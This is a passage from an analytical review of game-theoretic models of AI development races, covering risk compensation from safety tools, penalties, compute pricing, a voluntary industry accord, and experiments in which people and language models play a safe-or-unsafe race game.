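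In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, chaos appears even among players whose interests are closely aligned. They keep failing to coordinate, and on average they do worse than they would at the equilibrium. AI laboratories that all want to avoid a disaster might likewise fail to coordinate on avoiding it. None of these studies shows that the AI race is chaotic, but they make it unsafe to assume that a race with more participants will still settle into an equilibrium, even a different one.

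### Races inside races

The participants in a race can be hard to count. Models of a race between the United States and China treat each country as one decision-maker, but each contains companies that compete with each other and officials who want different things. Roussel and colleagues list these "nested games" among the limits of their two-state model. They note that an American governing party faces an election every few years, so it may favor short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest. A change of government could therefore change a country's strategy even if the race between the two states stayed the same.

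The number of firms inside a country can also decide what its rival does. In the coordination problem from *The Manhattan Trap*, a state holds back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other state will hold back. Suppose that the other state promises to pause, but any of its firms could break the promise. If each firm obeys with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest, these are the chances that all of them do:

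| Firms | Chance that all obey | Rival state's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Hold back |
| 3 | 51% | Hold back |
| 9 | 13% | Hold back |
| 10 | 11% (10.7%) | Race |

Adding the tenth firm makes the states race instead of holding back, even though it is no less likely to comply than the other nine. A model with only the two governments as participants would miss this. If a government could enforce the pause on all the firms at once, their decisions would no longer be independent, and its promise would be as credible with ten firms as with one.

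### New entrants

A new participant can also change what existing ones do. Suppose that A and B from the subsidy example are alone in the race and A is open. A new laboratory then enters with C's original gains and gifts but a starting position of 6.5 instead of 5. Although the newcomer is in third place and stays closed, its entry leads A to close, because staying open would lift the newcomer above B and cut A's lead from 2 to 1.5. If the newcomer had started at 5, A would have stayed open.

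A forecast that fixes the list of participants in advance can't account for changes to that list. The policy under study may itself change who takes part, since openness can help new developers get started. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states to their model would leave fewer situations in which a moratorium is rational, but this is a conjecture because they base it on the 2013 race model rather than their own. They also point out that a country that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence, so the danger might not end with the first success.

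*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats extra players as less of a problem. Its model has two players, but its discussion of limitations argues that with more, the cost of a disaster would still drop out of the comparison between any two of them. That may well be true if every player bears the cost equally whoever causes the disaster. But this cost is only one term in the payoffs, and pairwise comparisons can still give the wrong answer about the rest, as they do in the subsidy example.

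### What remains predictable

Some choices are predictable without knowing what anyone else will do. In the open-or-closed game, a laboratory should open if its own gain exceeds its largest gift to any rival, and stay closed if its gain is below its smallest gift. (Mladenovic and colleagues print this condition with the subscripts reversed, so it compares a laboratory's gain with what it receives.) By this rule, after the subsidy, C should open and B should stay closed. Only A's choice depends on the others, so a forecaster can predict it after working out what B and C will do.

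This test settles fewer cases as the race grows. Suppose a laboratory's own gain and its gifts to its rivals are all random draws from the same distribution. With *k* laboratories, the test works if the gain is the largest or smallest of these *k* numbers, which has a probability of 2/*k*. It therefore always works with two laboratories, but only two-thirds of the time with three and one-fifth of the time with ten. Real gains and gifts aren't random draws, and a laboratory can have a dominant choice even when the test fails, for instance if one rival is so far ahead that no other could catch it.

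Laggards may be easier to predict than leaders. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that a laboratory far behind the leaders can often gain by sharing its work openly, because the leaders have little use for it but outsiders can still improve it. That would help explain why Chinese companies that trail the American leaders release their models' weights, although a company may also do this to win customers from a better-known rival.

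A forecaster can also look for results that hold whatever the laboratories choose. After the subsidy, A still leads by at least 0.5 in all eight combinations of open and closed, so a forecaster could predict the winner without being able to predict any laboratory's decision.

If opening never hurts anyone, total progress is greatest when everyone opens. Before the subsidy, that would bring the total to 30.7, compared with 27.5 in equilibrium. Mladenovic and colleagues also state a condition for an equilibrium to maximize total progress, but it seems to be mistaken, because the equilibrium with a total of 27.5 meets it even though 30.7 is possible.

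When a model has several equilibria, researchers can look for what they have in common. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, does this for all subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of plans that remain best responses whatever has happened so far. If the hazard is low enough and the firms discount the future in a certain way, two firms that both start at the safety threshold race forever in every such equilibrium. If the hazard is high enough, they don't race forever in any of them. At hazards in between, the model doesn't predict whether the firms will race.

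Even then, Fudenberg and Koh can put an upper bound on the probability of a disaster by any given date. A firm can always pause by itself, and because its rival has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, pausing guarantees the firm a minimum payoff. No equilibrium can give it less, which rules out equilibria in which both firms behave too dangerously. The payoffs that firms can guarantee themselves later also raise the payoffs they can guarantee earlier, so repeating the argument tightens the bound.

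In a race between two firms, forecasters can predict the direction of some changes without knowing which equilibrium the firms will choose. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms can each widen the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium, but never narrow it. They have the opposite effect on the range for racing. With ten firms, however, a firm that paused alone would be relying on nine others to avoid a disaster, and any one of them could push the frontier past the safety threshold.

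## Rules, subsidies and safety research that can raise the risk

Participants respond to any policy that changes what they gain by racing, so measures other than openness can also backfire. In some models, better safety tools or cheaper computing power make a disaster more likely, and penalties for unsafe work do more harm than good.

### Safer shortcuts

Suppose someone invents a tool that makes every shortcut less dangerous, such as a monitor that catches some of the failures of a badly tested system. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It adds this tool to the 2013 race model, in the case where no team knows its own ability or any other team's.

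The tool multiplies the danger from a winner with safety level *s* by *k*, so the risk becomes *R* = *k*(1 − *s*) instead of 1 − *s*. At *k* = 0.5, every shortcut is half as dangerous but adds just as much to a team's score.

A small cut in safety of *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, as before. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *e*(1 − *R*). If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, the cut adds only *kε* to the danger. The gain and the loss are equal when

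$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,e(1-R)=\frac{k\varepsilon}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad R=1-\frac{k\mu}{en}.$$

The risk can't fall below zero, and it can't exceed *k*, which is the risk when teams take no precautions at all. Therefore

$$R=\min\left[k,\ \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{k\mu}{en}\right)\right].$$

For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.4, this gives:

| *k* | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
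| 1 (no tool) | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% |

A tool that halves the danger of every shortcut (*k* = 0.5) raises the risk from zero to 40%, because the teams drop four-fifths of their precautions. Each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so both would be better off if the tool didn't exist. As the tool removes more of the danger, the risk peaks at about 45% and then falls, because the teams have no precautions left to drop. Even a tool that removes 90% of the danger leaves a risk of 10%.

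The tool lowers the risk only if *k* is smaller than the race's initial risk. Five teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 start with a 60% risk. A tool with *k* = 0.8 raises their risk to 68%, while one with *k* = 0.5 lowers it to 50%. If teams were already taking almost no precautions, nearly any improvement would help.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which Robert Trager and four colleagues found a similar pattern. Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. It usually cancels only part of the benefit of seatbelts and cycle helmets, but it may cancel all of the benefit of safety research when companies are trying to outcompete each other. The exception is a company at its "performance boundary", where more performance would be prohibitively expensive. Such a company can't convert extra safety into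 performance, so safety research reliably reduces the risk. Small safety improvements therefore help most when companies were reckless to begin with.

However, Modeling Cooperation consider a rise in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In their model, risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. The *k* example similarly assumes that the tool works on every shortcut, and it has its own special rule, that the highest score always wins. It shows that a safety improvement can raise risk, but the benefit is more likely to be only partly offset.

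In Gan's model of laboratories passing through a dangerous period, better safety research leads them to race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and three laboratories kept to their old pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The model may understate the problem because it fixes how much safety work each laboratory does, so laboratories can respond to better methods by going faster but not by dropping precautions.

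### Trusting only yourself

A safety advance can also speed up a race if only one developer has it, or thinks it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "Saviour's Trap".

In its model, two players each consider deploying AGI at a cost of *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*, in which case the player who deploys it first gets *V* and the other gets nothing. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them *D*. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so if

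$$\underbrace{\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I}_{\text{deploying first}}>\underbrace{-(1-\pi)D}_{\text{rival deploys first}}\quad\Leftrightarrow\quad V>\frac{I}{\pi}.$$

The harm from a disaster appears on both sides and cancels out. With *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *D* = 100, a player deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, but expects to lose by deploying unless AGI is worth at least 37.5. The values in between form the "suicide region". If a disaster did twice as much harm, the region would extend to 62.5, but players would still deploy at 12.5.

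This cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, its rival will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival might wait too, the harm from a disaster matters again, as it does in the coordination problem from *The Manhattan Trap*.

Now suppose that each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of deploying first becomes

$$\pi_{\text{own}}V-I+D(\pi_{\text{own}}-\pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

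If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, it deploys once AGI is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5. If *D* is 200, it would deploy even a worthless AGI to prevent its rival from going first. These players hurry more the worse they think a disaster would be, so a small accident that convinced them a larger one would be terrible could speed them up.

The paper gives Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of leaders who have justified racing in this way. They can't all have the safest laboratory, but if one of them does, that laboratory may at least replace a more dangerous system with a safer one by racing. A safety breakthrough that one laboratory keeps to itself makes the trap worse because it widens the gap between *π*_own and *π*_rival, while a breakthrough that every laboratory adopts can close the gap.

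Two remedies in the paper would make players wait until AGI was worth enough to cover both players' expected losses, a threshold of 62.5 in this example. One is a liability of 2*D*, or 200, for whoever deploys an unsafe system. No company could post that much if *D* were the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller liability would still delay deployment. The paper's formula charges the developer only if the system turns out to be misaligned, but a developer would forfeit the bond it proposes for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not the system was misaligned.

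The other remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize. A share of 40% has the same effect as the liability. At 50%, nobody deploys AGI, however safe and valuable it is, because the winner pays the cost of deployment and gets no more than the loser. The paper argues that too much sharing is better than too little, because people can recover from a delay but not from extinction.

### When penalties cost more than they save

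The evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* centers on the choice between losing benefits and risking a disaster. The AI developers in the model tend to copy whoever earns more rather than work out their best responses.

The developers race in pairs over a number of rounds. Unsafe developers advance *v* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that destroys their own gains. In a short race, almost all the money comes from the final prize. Measured per round, as a fraction of what a safe winner would earn alone, the payoffs are roughly these:

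| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | (1 − *p*)*v* | (1 − *p*)*v*/2 |

Developers earn more if they are all safe than if they are all unsafe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But imitation favors safety only if a safe developer does better on average against an even mix of rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

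| Chance of a setback | Developers earn more if all are | Imitation leads them to be | Effect of punishing unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Suppresses beneficial speed |

In this model, over-regulation reduces benefits without causing more disasters. If the chance of a setback is 10%, unsafe developers earn 1.35 times as much as safe ones, even after allowing for setbacks. A regulator who forced everyone to be safe would eliminate the setbacks but reduce average earnings by about a quarter.

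These thresholds are based only on what developers earn. If each setback also caused outsiders losses nine times as large as the developer's, punishing unsafe work would become worthwhile at about 3% instead of 33%. The model therefore gives little reason to leave developers alone when an accident could harm millions of people.

The case for penalties also depends on how long the race is. In a very long race, the final prize matters little compared with the profits from each round. Some developers in the model start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. This threat of retaliation can keep everyone safe even when they would all earn more by skipping precautions. Suppose each round is worth 4 to the two developers together, precautions cost each of them 1, and nobody monitors them. They earn more by being unsafe if *p* is below 50%, but the copying strategy can deter them from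 skipping precautions once *p* is above 25%. When *p* is between 25% and 50%, *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging risk-taking.

Extra participants strengthen the case for penalties in a short race. A lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer. The lower threshold stays at 33%, but the upper one rises from 78% with two developers to 94% with five and 98% with ten. In a long race, extra participants weaken the case, because each developer pays for its own precautions out of a smaller share of the market. If the market is worth 6 per round and precautions cost 1, two developers earn more by being unsafe when *p* is below 33%, and five do when *p* is below 83%.

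Real companies don't all compete with one another equally. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same developers on networks in which each races only against its neighbors. If every developer has the same number of rivals, almost nothing changes. If a few have many rivals and most have only a few, unsafe work becomes much less common in short races. Penalties are still needed, but in a narrower range of cases.

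They also tried making the best-connected developers permanently safe. In short races, this drew many others toward safety when safety was best for everyone, and did relatively little damage when speed was best. In long races, making only the developer with the most rivals permanently safe, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, including in races where developers would have earned more by taking risks.

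The case for controlling only the largest AI companies depends on how the model measures success. A developer with many rivals adds up its earnings from all its races, so it looks successful and others copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the benefit of uneven networks nearly vanished. Their main simulations also had about a thousand developers, far more than there are companies at the frontier of AI.

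Rewards may be less likely to backfire than penalties. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later paper by Han and colleagues on taxes for unsafe development and subsidies for safe development. Both reduced the risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could suppress too much innovation.

### The price of computing power

A government can also influence safety through the price of computing power. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may also make its system harder to keep safe:

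$$\text{performance}=B\,X_p^{\beta},\qquad \text{safety}=\frac{A\,X_s^{\alpha}}{\text{performance}^{\theta}}.$$

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power used for performance and safety. Safety means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance, and *θ* measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

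If a developer doubles both amounts, its safety changes by a factor of 2 to the power *α* − *θβ*. When *θ* is above *α*/*β*, a developer that does more of everything becomes more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that, in this case, a higher price makes a race between identical developers safer. When *θ* is lower, a higher price makes the race more dangerous, because developers cut back on safety work they could otherwise have afforded.

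For example, suppose two identical developers with *α* = *β* = 0.5 lose only the prize in a disaster, and the other constants are set so that the risk starts at 33%. Solving the model's equations shows that doubling the price lowers the risk to 31% if *θ* is 2 but raises it to 41% if *θ* is 0.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of *θ* for frontier AI. It could be low or even negative where customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of self-driving cars. They think a substantial conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, which would favor a higher price. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of limiting computing power depended instead on the number of firms. A government that knew how many firms were racing could therefore still misjudge whether a policy would raise or lower the risk.

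A small subsidy for one developer's computing power can increase the danger unless *θ* is low, because the developer uses it to compete harder. A very large subsidy leaves rivals practically unable to compete, so the developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. As the price it pays for computing power approaches zero, so does the risk of disaster, provided that a disaster would harm the developers beyond the loss of the prize. But the policy works by creating a near-monopoly, with the dangers of concentrated power that Davidson and Hadshar describe. The rivals in the model also can't leave the race or get subsidies from another government.

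The best developer to subsidize also depends on *θ*. If performance strongly conflicts with safety, subsidizing the more productive developer is usually better, because helping the weaker one would narrow the gap between them and encourage both to cut corners on safety. If there is little conflict, subsidizing the weaker developer can be safer.

Jensen and colleagues define the most safety-conscious developer as the one that believes safety is most expensive to achieve. A government subsidy for this developer usually helps if the developer's beliefs are very different from its competitors', but often does harm if the developer is only somewhat more cautious. A moderately cautious developer with cheap computing power may use much of it to compete, and the government can't easily prevent this because the same chips can be used for safety work and for competing. These findings come from equilibria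 computed for particular parameter values, so they are better evidence that such subsidies can do harm than of how often they do.

### The White House Accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

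Gan predicts that it won't slow the race, because the hurdle for accepting another month of delay stays at 8.3% for three racing laboratories. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, each laboratory's counting only a third of the danger it adds accounts for 0.5, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. If a common rule set one pace for all three to maximize their joint payoff, the hurdle would be only 0.25%.

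Gan then removes these incentives to see what happens to the risk of catastrophe:

| Situation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger from its own research | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 12% |
| All follow a common rule | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory already takes into account all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The average of these two figures is 65%, but this average falls to 44% if the race starts with a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%.

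Gan fitted the 7.5 points to the speed he had assumed, so they don't measure how strongly the prize motivates real companies. No strength of contest can explain that speed if the dangerous period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. The laboratories in his model also choose one share of computing power for the whole period, so they can't react to each other's progress.

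The accord's audits could still make AI safer. Suppose they led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The laboratories would also raise the share used for capability from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share used for safety and a common rule on pace, it would be about 4%. The audits would raise the risk only if companies treated a good report as permission to take much bigger risks, as the teams do in the *k* example. Gan doesn't find that audits raise the risk, but the laboratories in his model can't cut their safety work after passing one.

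A voluntary promise to slow down would be harder to keep, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. If only one laboratory slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that would come from binding all three laboratories.

A smaller act of restraint could even make rivals speed up. When one laboratory slows slightly, the others become more likely to win. This gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but it also means that an extra month's lead improves their odds by more. Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business that each of the *N* laboratories keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is worth less. That multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 8 for four. If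 the prize were worth five times that business, rivals would respond to one laboratory's restraint by slowing down in a race of three, but by speeding up in a race of four.

OpenAI presented its agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling the accord. These agreements can improve safety work, but they don't commit the company to a pace. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. That would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed. A common speed limit would need a separate rule, and Gan notes that such a limit would raise questions of competition policy.

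## How people and language models behave in experimental races

Most race models assume that developers work out their best choice, or at least move gradually toward more rewarding choices. Experiments can test this assumption on people and, more recently, on language models. In the experiment closest to these models, the size of the risk affected people's choices much less than theory predicts, and their rivals' latest choices seemed to matter more.

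### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to race in pairs. The experiment keeps the choice between safe and unsafe work from the model in *To regulate or not*, which Han also worked on. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

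The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race, while a player who finished behind faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

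These are a player's average earnings in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At 60% and 90%, two players do far better if both always choose Safe. But a player can beat a rival who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race at 90%, that one choice would win the player the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it, and raise their expected earnings from about 59 points to about 99.

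Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but after the first round, people in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference wasn't significant in the regressions. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk.

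The theory predicts a much sharper response. In the paper's evolutionary model, if players reliably copy more successful strategies, they nearly always choose Unsafe at 10% and 60% and almost never at 90%. To fit what people did, Domingos and Han had to make success influence copying so weakly that a player would copy someone earning 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This may reflect how people judge risk, or just how little £2 mattered to them.

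### Copying the rival

Because their predictions had failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These analyses are exploratory, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

The rival's previous choice was the most consistent predictor of a player's choice in the main regressions. In the fullest one, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607). A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then have a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe. The association is weaker in the regression preregistered to test risk preferences, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There the odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

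This doesn't prove that people copied their rivals. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe most of the time regardless of what her rival does, and he copies her. Her Unsafe choices will then often follow his, even though his had no effect on her. Pairing people with a computer that chose at random would remove this problem.

If people respond to each other's conduct, openness can affect a race in a way that the equilibrium models of capability disclosure leave out, because teams in those models choose their precautions without seeing each other's. In a real race, news that a laboratory had shortened its testing might persuade others to shorten theirs, even if it revealed nothing about who was ahead, and news that a laboratory had kept to its precautions might persuade others to do the same. The experiment can't show which would happen more often among real developers.

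### Ahead, behind or level

The paper's title claims more about falling behind than its regressions support. In the fullest regression, being a step ahead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without each player's first-round choice, the effect is smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). The estimated effect also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. When both chose Unsafe, the coefficients imply that being ahead slightly raises the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Together, the predictors explain little of the variation in people's choices.

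Older experiments on patent races, in which players invest in research to reach a goal first, don't settle how people behave in races. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known economic model and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and a widening gap didn't turn the race into something like a monopoly. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, but this may have reflected a general tendency to invest more after making progress.

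Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gave players complete information and varied their starting positions. Players put in the most effort when tied, less when leading and least when following. This fits the idea that disclosure intensifies a race if it reveals that two rivals are level. It is also compatible with the idea that followers take more risks, because a follower can reasonably put less effort into a race it will probably lose and still gamble when it has little to lose by doing so. Kassab and Xie measured effort, whereas Domingos and Han measured how carefully people compete.

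Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after benefiting from spillovers, the knowledge that one competitor gains from another's research. This small piece of evidence on technology sharing suggests that a boost from a rival's work can make people try harder instead of relaxing. The reported results don't cover safety.

The AI race experiment also differs from most race models, in which a disaster ruins everyone. Only winners can suffer a setback in the experiment, so a player can escape the danger by losing. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other starts with Safe and then copies the first player. The copier finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points on average, while the winner averages 12. A participant could therefore choose Safe in order to lose, and that choice would be weak evidence of restraint in a race where the loser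 suffers too.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Five are lighter versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, although the paper's title calls them frontier models. The other two are Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people chose it 56% of the time. Here are the rates of Unsafe play by maximum risk for the models with published breakdowns, along with people's rates after the first round and the predictions of the evolutionary model with strong copying:

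| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the models matches the theory. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90% risk. The two GPT models hardly changed their choices as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it rarely chose Unsafe at 60% either. If so, its two copies usually settled on whichever choice gave them both the higher payoff, which may be much easier for two copies of one model than for rival companies.

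GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but different factors predicted its choices. When Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each group's choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. An algorithm that sorted the first five rounds into common patterns found eleven. People produced all of them, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two, both beginning with mutual Safe play. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model could therefore match the human average but miss the unusual players who might start a reckless race.

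The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to how they played. Pham and colleagues caution that a model told to be bold is following an instruction, which isn't the same as having a stable preference.

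It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices only when P meant Safe. The seven main models may understand the game better, but plausible moves alone wouldn't prove that they do.

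### Three, four and five companies

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger races, with 180 races in all. In this version, payoffs depend on how many companies choose each option. Each company's payoff per round appears below, along with how often the two models chose Unsafe:

| Companies | All Safe | All Unsafe | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
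| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play rose when the number of companies increased from three to four, then fell with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the bigger difference seems to be between two companies and three, since it chose Unsafe only about 55% of the time in the two-player races. But those races were part of a different experiment, so the jump may have other causes. Adding companies also lengthened the instructions and lowered the payoffs. If every company plays Safe, each loses 0.2 points a round in a group of five but would earn 1 point in a group of two. These results therefore can't isolate the effect of adding a third or fifth company, and they don't show how people would behave in a larger group.

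The larger races also show why it's hard to study the effect of falling behind. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When told to be very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think the pattern may have reversed because Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, so the most reckless companies tend to end up in the lead. The same problem affects the human data, because participants' own choices determined whether they were ahead.

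### Races around a table

Simulation games give players far more freedom. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early AI role-playing game, tried at more than 30 events to train professionals and explore possible futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports on 43 sessions of its successor, Intelligence Rising. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn, they divide their research effort and choose up to two other actions, without knowing what the other teams will do. They can also keep their research and actions secret.

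When all research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often races developed when research was secret, so we can't tell whether openness made them more likely. Public research in the game also lets rivals build on it as well as see who is ahead, so the effects of sharing technology and sharing information about progress can't be separated. The designers had also set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

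Few games had an agreement to slow down, and in those that did, usually at least one team with substantial research capacity broke it. The facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and breaking the agreement was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the field well. Some games included an earlier pause in development, and these often ended better.

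Players in the games also did things that most race models exclude, since participants in those models can usually only go faster, slow down or stop. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. A policy that widened the leader's advantage could therefore provoke sabotage even if it persuaded everyone to develop more carefully. Teams stole each other's research in many games, and China sometimes blockaded or invaded Taiwan to gain an advantage in computer chips. The number of participants could also shrink. The Chinese government and company often behaved as one team from the start, whereas American companies bargained with their government and sometimes deceived it.

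These are impressions, not measurements, from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Facilitators also decided what many actions achieved, and dice rolls determined much of the rest. The sessions are good evidence that informed people can think of these moves, but not of how often governments would make them.

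### What the players could see

As far as we know, none of the experiments described here varied what participants could see of their rivals while keeping the rest of the race the same. In the race for £2, everyone saw their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. They could therefore see both the rival's capability and its restraint, so we can't tell which affected their choices, or whether they would have been more careful knowing less. In Intelligence Rising, the teams decided what to hide, and those that hid their research may have been planning to behave differently anyway.

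A direct test would randomly assign pairs of players to see only each other's progress, only each other's choices, both or neither. If unsafe behavior spreads by example, players who see choices should copy each other more than those who don't. If the 2013 race model is right about close rivals, players who see only progress should take more risks when they are nearly tied than when they are far apart. The setback would also have to affect both players, so that neither could avoid the danger by losing.
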